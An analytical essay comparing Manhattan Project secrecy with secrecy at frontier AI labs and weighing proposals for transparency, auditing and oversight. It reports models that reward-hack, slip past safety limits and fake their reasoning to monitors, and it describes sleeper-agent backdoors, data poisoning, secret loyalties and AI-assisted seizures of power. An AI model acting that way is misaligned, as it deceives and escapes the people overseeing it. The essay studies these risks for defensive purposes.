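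Even with the design, the Soviet Union was 49 months behind the United States. Without spies, it would have been at least 61 to 67 months behind, by the department's estimate. One reason for the delay was that Soviet leaders were slow to commit resources. In September 1944 the head of the scientific work, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, for more support. Another reason was limited industrial capacity. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that in June 1945 American officials believed they led the Soviet Union by three to ten years in production facilities. Secrecy failed to hide the project or its central design, but the United States still had a monopoly for four years because building a bomb also required factories to make plutonium.

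### What Germany and Japan did not learn

The Soviet Union was an ally at the time. Secrecy worked against the countries the United States was fighting. American authorities quickly caught most German spies, and neither Germany nor Japan got an agent into the project. Physicists in Germany heard rumours and suspected that a bomb project was under way, but learned nothing more.

It's less clear what this secrecy prevented. Germany had made little progress, and Klaus Gottstein argues that it gave up on a bomb because building one looked too slow and expensive to help win the war. In October 1941 Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear theorist, called the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction "imagination run wild", at least for the near future. Prologue Magazine puts the total cost of the American project at $2 billion, and German leaders might have reconsidered if they had known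 the Americans were spending that much. Hiding the project's existence and size may therefore have mattered more than hiding any technical result.

One withheld result is said to have misled the Germans. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to keep the chain reaction going. Graphite works only if it absorbs few neutrons. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured its absorption and found it low enough, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Germany got a figure more than twice as high, and the Germans relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Physicists at Cambridge made a similar overestimate, but their colleagues could check it against Fermi's figure, which Bothe did not have.

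*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) challenges this story. Its documents show that German physicists had another reason to prefer heavy water. Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that, for the same mass of uranium, carbon would multiply neutrons only a tenth as much as heavy water. Bothe's graphite also contained enough boron, which absorbs neutrons, to make it useless in practice. According to EPJ Plus, the Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally low-boron petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have had to find some. Withholding the figure probably helped less than people used to think.

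### The Smyth Report

Officials began discussing a public account of the project in 1943, and in March 1944 they asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist working on it, to write one. The *Smyth Report* came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and "can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed". He did not expect most citizens to follow the physics, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to them.

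Groves wanted the report for a different reason. So many people knew parts of the story that he could not keep all of it secret, but an official account could limit what they said. In his foreword, he warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth observed in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and people who wanted to reveal as little as possible had supported the same document.

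The report named the main sites and explained fission, chain reactions and the project's administration. In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) used Smyth's letters to show that officials kept the basic nuclear physics but removed the work on detonating the bomb, including implosion, which uses explosives to compress the plutonium. They also removed the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Hanford got two paragraphs, though it had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves justified cutting the metallurgy and chemistry on the grounds that an ordinary scientist could hardly do such work without materials that only the project had. Groves also asked for more names in the report, because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

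Smyth later mentioned two other omissions: the design of the barriers that separated uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge, and the tendency of xenon to absorb neutrons, which had almost stopped Hanford's reactors from working. Voters had little use for either fact, but both would have been extremely useful to anyone building a bomb. The report is therefore a good example of a government informing the public without publishing its most important methods.

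Smyth thought the disclosure made possible the public debate that put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, and the debate over international control. He thought it was impossible to tell how much the report or the spies had helped other countries, but that both probably mattered less than the news from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. He noted that the Soviet Union also built a hydrogen bomb quickly, although the United States had released no official information about its own. Smyth was judging his own work, but his point about Hiroshima is persuasive, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave rival labs similar news.

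Outsiders went further than the report. In Princeton Alumni Weekly, one physicist's child recalls that a group at the University of Pennsylvania worked out the physics behind it and submitted a book in 1946. Security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and the group agreed to drop its discussion of implosion.

The report also came too late for the public to debate whether to build or use the bomb, because the government had already built two kinds and used both. Citizens could still use it to argue about who should control atomic energy. If an AI developer published a similar account only after its system had transformed the economy or the balance of power, the public would have missed the chance to influence the most important decisions.

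### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted disclosure before the bomb was ready. According to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*, he learned of the project in 1943 and contributed to it, but worried more about its political consequences. He expected secret, competing programmes to cause an arms race, with each side afraid of what the other might discover. In a 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, he argued that a temporary advantage, however large, might matter less than a permanent threat to everyone's security. He urged approaching the Soviet Union early about controlling the new weapon.

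Telling Stalin that the bomb was coming would have spread little new knowledge, since his spies had already told him. Whether he would have offered anything in return is much less certain. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal to tell him. Bohr tried again in a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, calling for an open world in which countries could see what others were doing and so have grounds to trust them. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and the arms race had begun.

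### Kantrowitz's essay and its critics

Bohr was asking both sides to open up. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a democracy would gain from openness even if its rival stayed closed. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that adversaries would learn from it too, but believed that the democracy would gain more over a long peacetime rivalry.

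His main reason was that secret projects are bad at correcting mistakes. Anyone can fix an ordinary error without embarrassing the boss, but powerful people protect what he called "cherished" errors, which their money or reputation depends on. In open science, critics can attack such errors in journals and at meetings, while in a secret project the argument becomes a political fight that the more powerful side usually wins. Secrecy also hides waste and failure, and more people abuse it as they see that they can do so safely.

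Kantrowitz did not want governments to publish everything. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Its success depended partly on whether enemy decoys could fool it. He proposed that the government keep its own decoy designs secret but pay academics outside the secret programme to study the underlying science in public. Citizens could then judge the plan without seeing the designs.

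He had to explain why secrecy seemed to work so well in the Second World War. He answered that the wartime organisations were new, their staff brought habits from open science, and corruption takes time to spread. The Manhattan Project fits this explanation but ended too soon to test it.

Critics reply that he gives little evidence that secret organisations get steadily worse. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has worked in secret for decades without obviously declining. It probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before academics did. Companies also often develop products in secret, and many do well. If the harm from secrecy stays constant rather than growing, a government may be right to keep accepting it.

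This is a good objection to Kantrowitz's claim about decline, but it is weaker against his point about cherished errors. A company that develops a bad phone in secret finds out when nobody buys it, but a company that is wrong about the safety of an AI model it uses only internally may not find out until something goes wrong. Kantrowitz named AI among the technologies that would require much more openness than nuclear weapons had.

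### How AI differs from the bomb

Spies could again learn about a powerful system long before legislators do. Legislators could miss much more this time, because developers can use a secret AI model for months to help build its successor, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it.

The Manhattan Project was also run by a government. Congress knew little about it, but Groves answered to an elected president and could not keep the bomb for himself. The head of an AI company answers to a board and investors, and the company owns what it builds. But a company cannot hide its spending in a defence bill, as the Manhattan Project did with $800 million. It has to raise money and find customers, which is easier if it tells people what its models can do. A company's secrecy is therefore less accountable than the project's was, but probably harder to maintain.

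AI companies also have commercial rivals that can legally hire their staff and study their products. AI companies today are in a position more like that of physicists in early 1939, before governments took control, than that of scientists at Los Alamos. In March 1939, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold back papers on fission, but the agreement became pointless within days because a group in Paris had published similar work. A company that withholds a method has the same problem if any competitor would publish it.

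The largest difference between nuclear and AI secrets is how much a rival needs besides the idea. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm fits on a page, and a researcher who changes jobs can remember it. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is a large supply of chips, which rival companies already own for ordinary business. A leaked AI method could therefore be useful within months, whereas the leaked bomb design took years to put to use.

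## A secret AGI project: Daniel Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo expects the first AGI project to be kept secret from the public, much as the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he runs, published his essay on the subject in April 2025, a year after he drafted it. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, a stricter definition than OpenAI's. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before 2030, and that only a few people would know.

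### Who would know

Kokotajlo guessed, without giving data, that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed internally. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear that the public would react badly, competitors would race harder to catch up, and the government might shut the project down. Meanwhile, they would use the secret system to automate their research and build better systems, so each month of secrecy would hide more progress than the last.

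Keeping the secret would also get easier. Companies would divide their staff into silos as they improved security, and AGI could do research that once needed many people, any of whom might have talked to a reporter. Kokotajlo allows that a company could hardly hide AGI if the only way to train it was to have it learn from millions of customers. Otherwise, he expects only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff to know what the latest systems can do. A few dozen people would have to find out whether those systems were trustworthy.

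An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide what to do. They might have to choose whether the company's lawyers could use the system to win lawsuits, whether the AI should report its makers to the public if they became corrupt, and whose side it should take in a dispute between the company and the government. They might also have to decide whether to spend a lot of time and money retraining a system that already seemed to be behaving well, so that people could read its thoughts. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, but concluded from calculations that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with equally high stakes in an AGI project, but expects them to rely more on speculation than the physicists did.

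Kokotajlo predicts that company leaders would tell the White House about the project, even if they were acting against everyone else's interests. If they hid the project from the President, an employee who raised the alarm might persuade him to stop it. If they had already asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would see the same employee as a traitor and could help discredit the leak. He would also struggle to check the company's safety claims, because he lacks the expertise and any specialist he consulted might leak the secret.

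This is the least certain part of the forecast. Kokotajlo explains why a company would tell the President about its system, but assumes that the President would accept the company's account. A President might well distrust the company and take control, as Bostrom expected governments to do. Even so, telling the President may do little to inform anyone else, since most of Congress did not know about the atomic bomb while it was being developed.

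### Mistakes and temptations

Kokotajlo thinks the small group will most likely believe its superhuman systems are aligned when they are not. A system might have learned unintended goals, or a slightly wrong version of the intended ones. It might have the right goals but lose them when its circumstances change. It might also pursue exactly the intended goals, with disastrous effects that nobody foresaw, or share its makers' vices. He gives these outcomes rough probabilities, but they add up to 95% and their numbering doesn't match his list, so they are not much use as a forecast.

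Kokotajlo worries most about flaws that lead a system to hide them. Engineers can learn from a rocket that explodes and try again, but they may not get a second try with a system that is more capable than they are and hides its flaws. He expects hurried development, much of it automated, to produce at least a few such flaws.

If the systems are aligned, the group that controls them could order them to help it take over the US government. Less dramatically, Kokotajlo argues, leaders who made reckless decisions on the way to AGI might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AIs how to avoid one. A single insider could also train the systems to be loyal to him without the rest of the group knowing.

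*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the same month, shows both outcomes. In its "race" ending, the people in charge trust systems that are misaligned. In its "slowdown" ending, the AI is aligned and a tiny group holds enormous power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step of the story was the group's best guess about what would happen next. The scenario makes the argument easier to picture, but its detail is not evidence that the events are likely.

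### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad because it would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He believed the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first.

By 2025 he thought the race was already happening, and that rivals would go about as fast as they could whether or not the leader announced its progress. He thought a serious slowdown would require an international agreement. He expected the Chinese government to learn of the leader's progress through spying and hacking, even if Americans did not. He had also lost faith in responsible people, because he now thought the chaos would tempt even them to abuse their power.

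He had also been treating openness as a single scale from total secrecy to the release of code and weights. He now supported a middle position. The public would know what the latest systems could do and could criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the latest models and look for mistakes in the safety case. The weights would be kept secure so that terrorists could not get them. None of this requires a company to publish its training methods, though his group later asked in *AI 2040 transparency plan* who should see those as well. In 2025 he therefore still agreed with Sutskever that a company nearing AGI should not release everything, but he disagreed about how much the public needed to know.

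### What he wanted companies to disclose

Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He then proposed commitments, and eventually laws, that would make it hard to break the promise unnoticed:

- Once its models reach an agreed score on certain benchmarks, a company publishes the best scores of its internal models on every capability of interest.
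- At least ten thousand outside researchers get access to every model the company is still using internally. They use it over the internet, without the weights, and the company monitors them heavily.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Employees can criticise it in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo had already proposed a more modest version with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The article appeared shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill on which the two men disagreed. They wanted a lab to tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, without saying how it had achieved it. They also wanted companies to publish the documents that set out how their models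 should behave, so that users could tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Companies would also publish safety cases for internal models, with trade secrets blacked out. The public could comment on these safety cases, but no regulator would have to approve them. The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks, and they suggested starting from the wording in SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the federal AI Safety Institute could announce a new capability without naming the lab. This would spare the lab some embarrassment, but so few labs work at the frontier that rivals could probably guess which one it was. The public would also learn that somebody had built a dangerous system without learning whom to question about it.

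Transparency soon had other supporters. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts both men in a growing coalition, and by then Ball, who had argued against secrecy, was working at the White House. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* also called for legal requirements. But Anthropic's proposed framework would have a company publish a system card "at the time of deployment of a new model". If deployment means release to customers, a company that keeps its best model for its own research would never have to publish one for it. Kokotajlo's proposals cover models in internal use, where he expects most of the danger.

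### Would disclosure speed up other American companies?

Kokotajlo's answer to the worry that disclosure would spread AI capabilities is mostly about China. He argues that the Chinese government would already know about the project, and that a safety case would not help it go faster. This argument does not cover American competitors or the developers of open-weight models, who have no spy agencies working for them. They would learn from a high score that a line of research works, as they did from OpenAI's charts for o1, and the score would help them persuade investors to fund a copy.

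Suppose a rival needs four months to reproduce a capability after hearing about it, as DeepSeek did, and the leader would otherwise have kept quiet for six months. The rival would catch up in month 10 if the leader kept quiet and in month 4 if it disclosed immediately, so disclosure would shorten the lead by six months. If gossip and staff changing jobs would have carried the news to the rival by month 2, the rival would have caught up in month 6 anyway, and disclosure would shorten the lead by only two months. If the rival was already on the same path and would have finished in month 5 regardless, disclosure would shorten the lead by one month.

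Kokotajlo assumes something like the last case when he says that rivals are racing as hard as they can. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) offers some evidence against him, reporting that Anthropic pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model that allowed it to improve security. A company that can slow down for security is not going as fast as it can, and news of a rival's lead might make it less willing to slow down again. However, OpenAI and an Anthropic employee announced the most striking results of 2026 themselves, so competitors already had the news most likely to spur them on, and a table of scores would have added less.

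Giving ten thousand researchers access is riskier, because a rival could train on the answers they collect. DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models on 800,000 examples, which is only 80 per researcher. But a rival could not count on thousands of researchers to help it. If the company limited each researcher to 1,000 answers, 800 of them would have to work together to collect 800,000.

But a strict limit also hampers people looking for rare misbehaviour, and they would want to read the model's chain of thought, which is the most useful part for anyone copying the model. Monitoring is also difficult because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks a lot like a criminal asking for help with one. Broad access therefore has the most serious drawbacks of Kokotajlo's proposals, while a safety case with the trade secrets removed probably has the least serious.

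The disadvantage of disclosing also depends on whether every company has to do it. A company that discloses alone helps its competitors and learns nothing from them. If a law required disclosure, the American companies would all learn about one another, and outsiders could see which of them were careless. The leader would still lose more than the companies behind it and would have less time to pause for safety work, which was Bostrom's original concern. Foreign open-weight developers could read the disclosures without publishing anything in return.

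### Would ten thousand outsiders find real flaws?

In return, Kokotajlo expects 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to go into analysing safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. The arithmetic is plausible. If 30 people inside a company judge whether its system is safe, 10,000 outsiders would be about 333 times as many.

Outsiders could know much less than the insiders and still be useful. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, and everyone works independently. Thirty insiders would then have a 26% chance of finding it between them. If each outsider is only a hundredth as likely to succeed, ten thousand outsiders would have a 63% chance. But if the flaw shows up only in training records that outsiders cannot see, they have no chance of finding it, however many there are. The calculation also fails if the model can detect tests and behaves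 well in all of them. If each outsider reported one suspicious result, each of the 30 insiders would have about 333 reports to check.

Outsiders would probably do best at criticising a company's intentions. If the company publishes the goals it wants its AI to follow, lawyers, economists and former officials can point out harmful effects that a few dozen engineers missed. To find hidden goals, researchers need to experiment on the model itself and may need to know how the company rewarded it, as the training of R1's chain of thought showed.

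Outside researchers also need to be free to say what they find. *Total research transparency would be nice* criticizes the requirement that outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, justify in advance every piece of information they want to share publicly. On those terms, ten thousand researchers could find a serious flaw and be unable to warn the public. Kokotajlo doesn't discuss publication rights for his outside researchers, which may matter as much as how many researchers there are.

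### Mathematics from unreleased models

Kokotajlo's guess about the delay looks too pessimistic, at least for news of mathematical results. In 2026, the public heard about several such results from unreleased models within days or weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Route | What outsiders did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Attempts at ten research-level proofs | OpenAI's website | The model |
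| 8 September | A proof about the equations of fluid flow, from a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's website and social media posts | The model |
| 20 November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic employee's own website | The model, or which version of Claude it was |
| 24 November | Employees' fears that they could not safely release the best models | Unnamed sources speaking to Axios | The test records behind those fears |

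OpenAI already had a habit of publishing results before releasing the model that produced them. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared an internal model's attempts at problems that experts had set to test AI systems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added solutions to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The solutions came from an internal version of Astra about a month before its release. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding them took about $2,000 of computing at the price of an existing model.

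The September result was much bigger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the work to 28 August, while Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives 1 September. On either date, OpenAI was already using a stronger model internally before it began to release Astra, its newest public model, on 3 September.

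About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours, for a total of up to 880,000 hours, which is what 440 full-time workers would put in over a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, but the figure supports Kokotajlo's point that a company could soon do a lot of research with very few people knowing about it.

In posts collected by Code Newsletter, OpenAI called the new model "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks" and said its training was continuing. The announcement came far sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, but that description was a poor substitute for the table of scores he wanted. A proof about fluids doesn't show how good a model is at breaking into networks or improving its own successor. Axios also reports a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians, which outsiders cannot settle by checking the proof's logic, because that doesn't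 show where its ideas came from.

Anthropic's news came out less formally. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that in August Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but made progress on a related problem. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, had a proof. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that he found it late on a Sunday and asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about "my ability to announce", because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. He posted it that Friday, the day after the sale. The public waited only five days, but investors who bought shares on the first day didn't know about the proof.

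International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude Alpöge had used. Outsiders could still check the proof, because he had published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Alpöge had also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody outside could check. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this claim was a joke and that he apologised for it three days later.

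Lean can confirm a mathematical proof, but no program can confirm that a model is aligned. Ten thousand outsiders reviewing a safety case would therefore depend much more on what the company chose to show them than if they were checking a proof.

### What employees told Axios

Axios published Mills's report four days after Alpöge's announcement. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control. Reinforcement learning had made them better at cheating to earn rewards, including by getting around safety limits. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring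 them.

Some staff thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also argued about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Much of this resembles what Kokotajlo described. Companies were using models that the public did not have, the models showed signs of flaws that hide themselves, and people argued about them mostly in private. But the secret was less well kept than he expected, since more than two dozen people talked to a single reporter. Leaders had also given general warnings. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so the forecast about AGI remains untested.

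The report also shows which facts become public without a law requiring disclosure. OpenAI and Alpöge announced what their models had achieved in mathematics, but the public learned only from anonymous employees how badly the models had behaved in some internal tests. OpenAI did, however, publish accounts of some harmful incidents with unreleased models that year. Kokotajlo had expected leaders to hide capabilities for fear of a backlash, but in 2026 a company that announced a famous theorem received mostly admiration. A backlash was more likely to follow evidence that the company could not control its models.

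The employees' claims warrant caution because Mills's sources were anonymous, and those who wanted training to stop had a reason to stress the worst results. Still, the companies do not deny the central claim in the replies she quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

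Some members of Congress responded quickly. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. It also reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time that morning, but it does not show that the Axios report caused the fall.

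Like the congressmen who questioned Patterson in 1945, they knew that something important was happening but had little evidence to work with. Of the measures that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, an announcement that stronger models existed would have added little, because OpenAI had already made one. With a safety case for each internal model, Congress would have learned why the company thought it acceptable to keep using a system that its own staff found hard to control. Legal protection might have let some of the sources give their names and answer questions under oath. Neither safety cases nor legal protection would have required a company to reveal its training methods.

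Some people in the industry would rather keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a plan to give outsiders limited access through business, science and mathematics products, and adds that researchers see risks in internal use too. The plan would keep criminals away from the models, but it would also make the arrangement Kokotajlo warned about permanent. Customers would see the theorems and the products, while a company's own staff used the full model to build the next one. If the law required system cards only for released models, the company would not have to publish one for the full model.

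## Hidden loyalties in AI models and the concentration of power

Customers who see only an internal model's theorems and products can't tell whom it serves. Kokotajlo mentioned that a single insider might train a company's systems to be loyal to him without his colleagues knowing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power.

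Coups have always needed people to drive the tanks, guard the prisoners and keep the ministries running, and any of these people can refuse or warn the intended victims. AI that could do most skilled work, and eventually control weapons, would replace many of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use such AI to seize power. Its leader could have AI systems openly loyal to him, somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or the group could keep the strongest systems to itself.

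Nobody has yet staged such a coup. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models still lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation needed to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might soon have them. They considered cruder tampering already feasible, such as training a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase.

### What would expose each kind of loyalty or control

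A president could order the armed forces to use AI that obeys him personally, or a chief executive could have the company's AI agents follow his instructions over its lawyers' objections. A developer could expose either arrangement just by publishing the document that sets out whom a model obeys and how it responds to illegal orders, which would reveal nothing about training to rivals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties this open. The scrutiny has to come early, though, because a leader who already commands an obedient AI army has less reason to care what the public thinks.

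*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody has intentionally given a model, so that it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. That actor, the "principal", could be a state, a company or an executive. In the narrowest form, a particular signal triggers one action, such as inserting a flaw into a program. In the broadest, the model looks for ways to help its principal in everything it does and chooses how to do so. A published document would not reveal a secret loyalty, because it would leave the loyalty out. Auditors would need the developer to disclose how it made the model, including the training data, a log of who changed what, and the weights. Only a few people would need to receive this disclosure.

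A group with exclusive access to a model that plans, hacks and persuades much better than anyone else's could use it to gain power without tampering with it, because ordinary obedience would be enough. Legislators and the public would need to know that the model exists, what it can do and who may use it. Inspectors would also have to check what those people use it for, reading the usage logs in confidence because they contain trade secrets and private material.

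Few people read such logs, even inside the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what companies have said about delegating their research to AI agents. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. Its staff read about 50 of those, or at most one in a million of all transcripts.

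If an executive set a few hundred agents to work on a private project, colleagues would be unlikely to come across it. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned agents, but the shortage of people reading the agents' work would also help an ambitious person. The researchers want a federal body to set a minimum reporting standard, because companies now disclose figures voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures.

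### Grok in 2025

xAI, Musk's AI company, provided a small example of how somebody can quietly make an AI system push a political message. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok began in the early hours of 14 May 2025 to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. Two days later xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. A system prompt is text that a developer puts in front of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

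An employee made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed xAI's normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Engadget notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February.

Outsiders noticed the May change because it was clumsy. Someone who asks about a recipe and gets a reply about South Africa knows something is wrong. An instruction that slanted only Grok's answers about South African politics might have gone unnoticed for months. Grok's replies attributed the behavior to its system prompt, but outsiders could not rely on that explanation because chatbots often generate false statements. Grok also produced replies questioning the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust,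 and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. IT-Online quotes its promise that the public would be able to review every change and comment on it. This disclosure was cheap and useful. A prompt reveals next to nothing about how to train a model, and anyone who can read will spot an order to talk about South Africa. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is actually running, and an employee who can get around code review may be able to get around publication as well.

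In July, the newer Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said it emerged from the model's information about its own origins. If so, Grok had not been instructed to do it, and someone reading the prompt would have found nothing wrong. This was not a secret loyalty by the paper's definition, which requires intent, but users would have seen the same behaviour if it had been intentional.

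A developer can normally stop a behaviour that comes from a prompt by deleting the instruction. A disposition that comes from training cannot be deleted this way, because it depends on billions of weights that nobody can read directly, and further training may not remove it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only good code, and simple attempts to remove the trigger failed.

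### Anthropic's auditing experiment

Researchers at Anthropic tested what auditors need to find a disposition of this kind. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams with different levels of access to discover it. The team that could only question the model, as an ordinary user can, failed. Dillingham and colleagues report that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and that most outside auditors have no more access than the team that failed.

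The weights were useful because researchers have tools for looking inside a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) cite the experiment as evidence that sparse autoencoders can recover a hidden objective. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into parts that a person can try to interpret. Asking the model directly about its objective worked much less well. Lamerton and Roger put the success rate of this approach at zero under realistic conditions, though *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls the results mixed.

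The experiment is good evidence that user access is not enough, but it involved only one objective, which researchers had planted, and the auditors knew there was something to find. In a real audit, most models would presumably have no hidden objective, and the auditors would have to decide when to stop looking. The successful auditors had both weights and data, so the result does not show whether either would have been enough alone, which matters because a company might be willing to share only one. They also received the true training data, which a conspirator would try to disguise or delete.

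Lamerton and Roger's own 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. Questioning the model rarely exposed a planted loyalty, even when auditors knew whom it favoured. Checking the training data did flag suspicious examples, though less precisely as those examples became rarer.

Access to the training data makes an auditor's job much easier, as a rough calculation shows. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Suppose somebody hides 250 such documents among a billion. An inspector who reads a random 1.2% of the collection, or 12 million documents, has a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. An AI monitor could read that many, though people could not. An auditor without the data has to guess what would trigger the behaviour. Testing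 100 possible beneficiaries in 100 situations, 20 times each, takes 200,000 conversations and still misses any beneficiary who is not on the list.

However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* finds gaps in every kind of check that developers now use. Reading the system prompt has an obvious gap too, since a reader may not recognise that a document is malicious.

| What the auditor examines | What this can reveal | What the auditor may miss |
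|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Open bias and clumsy instructions | Loyalties that appear only in rare situations, or only when the model does not suspect a test |
| The system prompt | Instructions written in words | Anything that comes from training |
| The training data | Examples that teach the model to favour somebody | Examples that look innocent but still pass on a trait |
| The weights | Signs that one person or organisation has a special influence on what the model does | Loyalties that look like ordinary knowledge about that person |
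| The model's work as it happens | Large or blatant favours | Small favours, or any favour if the conspirator has also corrupted the monitor |

### Who should check

Auditors with this much access would have power, so it matters whom they work for. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every institution that can now evaluate frontier models for the American government belongs to the executive branch. That branch has good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalties to the president. It also has so much influence over AI companies that one might tilt its model in the president's favour without being asked. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI labs, and the executive branch controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases.

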